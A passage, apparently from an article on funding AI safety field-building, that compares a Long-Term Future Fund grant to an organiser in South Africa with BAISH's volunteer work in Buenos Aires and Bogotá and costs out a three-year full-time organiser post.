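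Other donors do pay salaries. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, gave Benjamin Sturgeon $12,000 for four months of research and field-building in South Africa, according to Longterm Wiki. That is $3,000 a month, the same as BAISH's rate. Sturgeon later became strategic director of AI Safety South Africa. The grant may not have led to that job, but it paid for the kind of work that volunteers in Buenos Aires and Bogotá do at night. The fund is now reorganising and warns that its payments may be late.

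At BAISH's rate, employing a full-time organiser for three years would cost $108,000, about a sixth of Condor Camp's second grant. With that much job security, the organiser could follow the same students from their first course to their first paper, and would have time to ask the university or a science council to pay for a fourth year.
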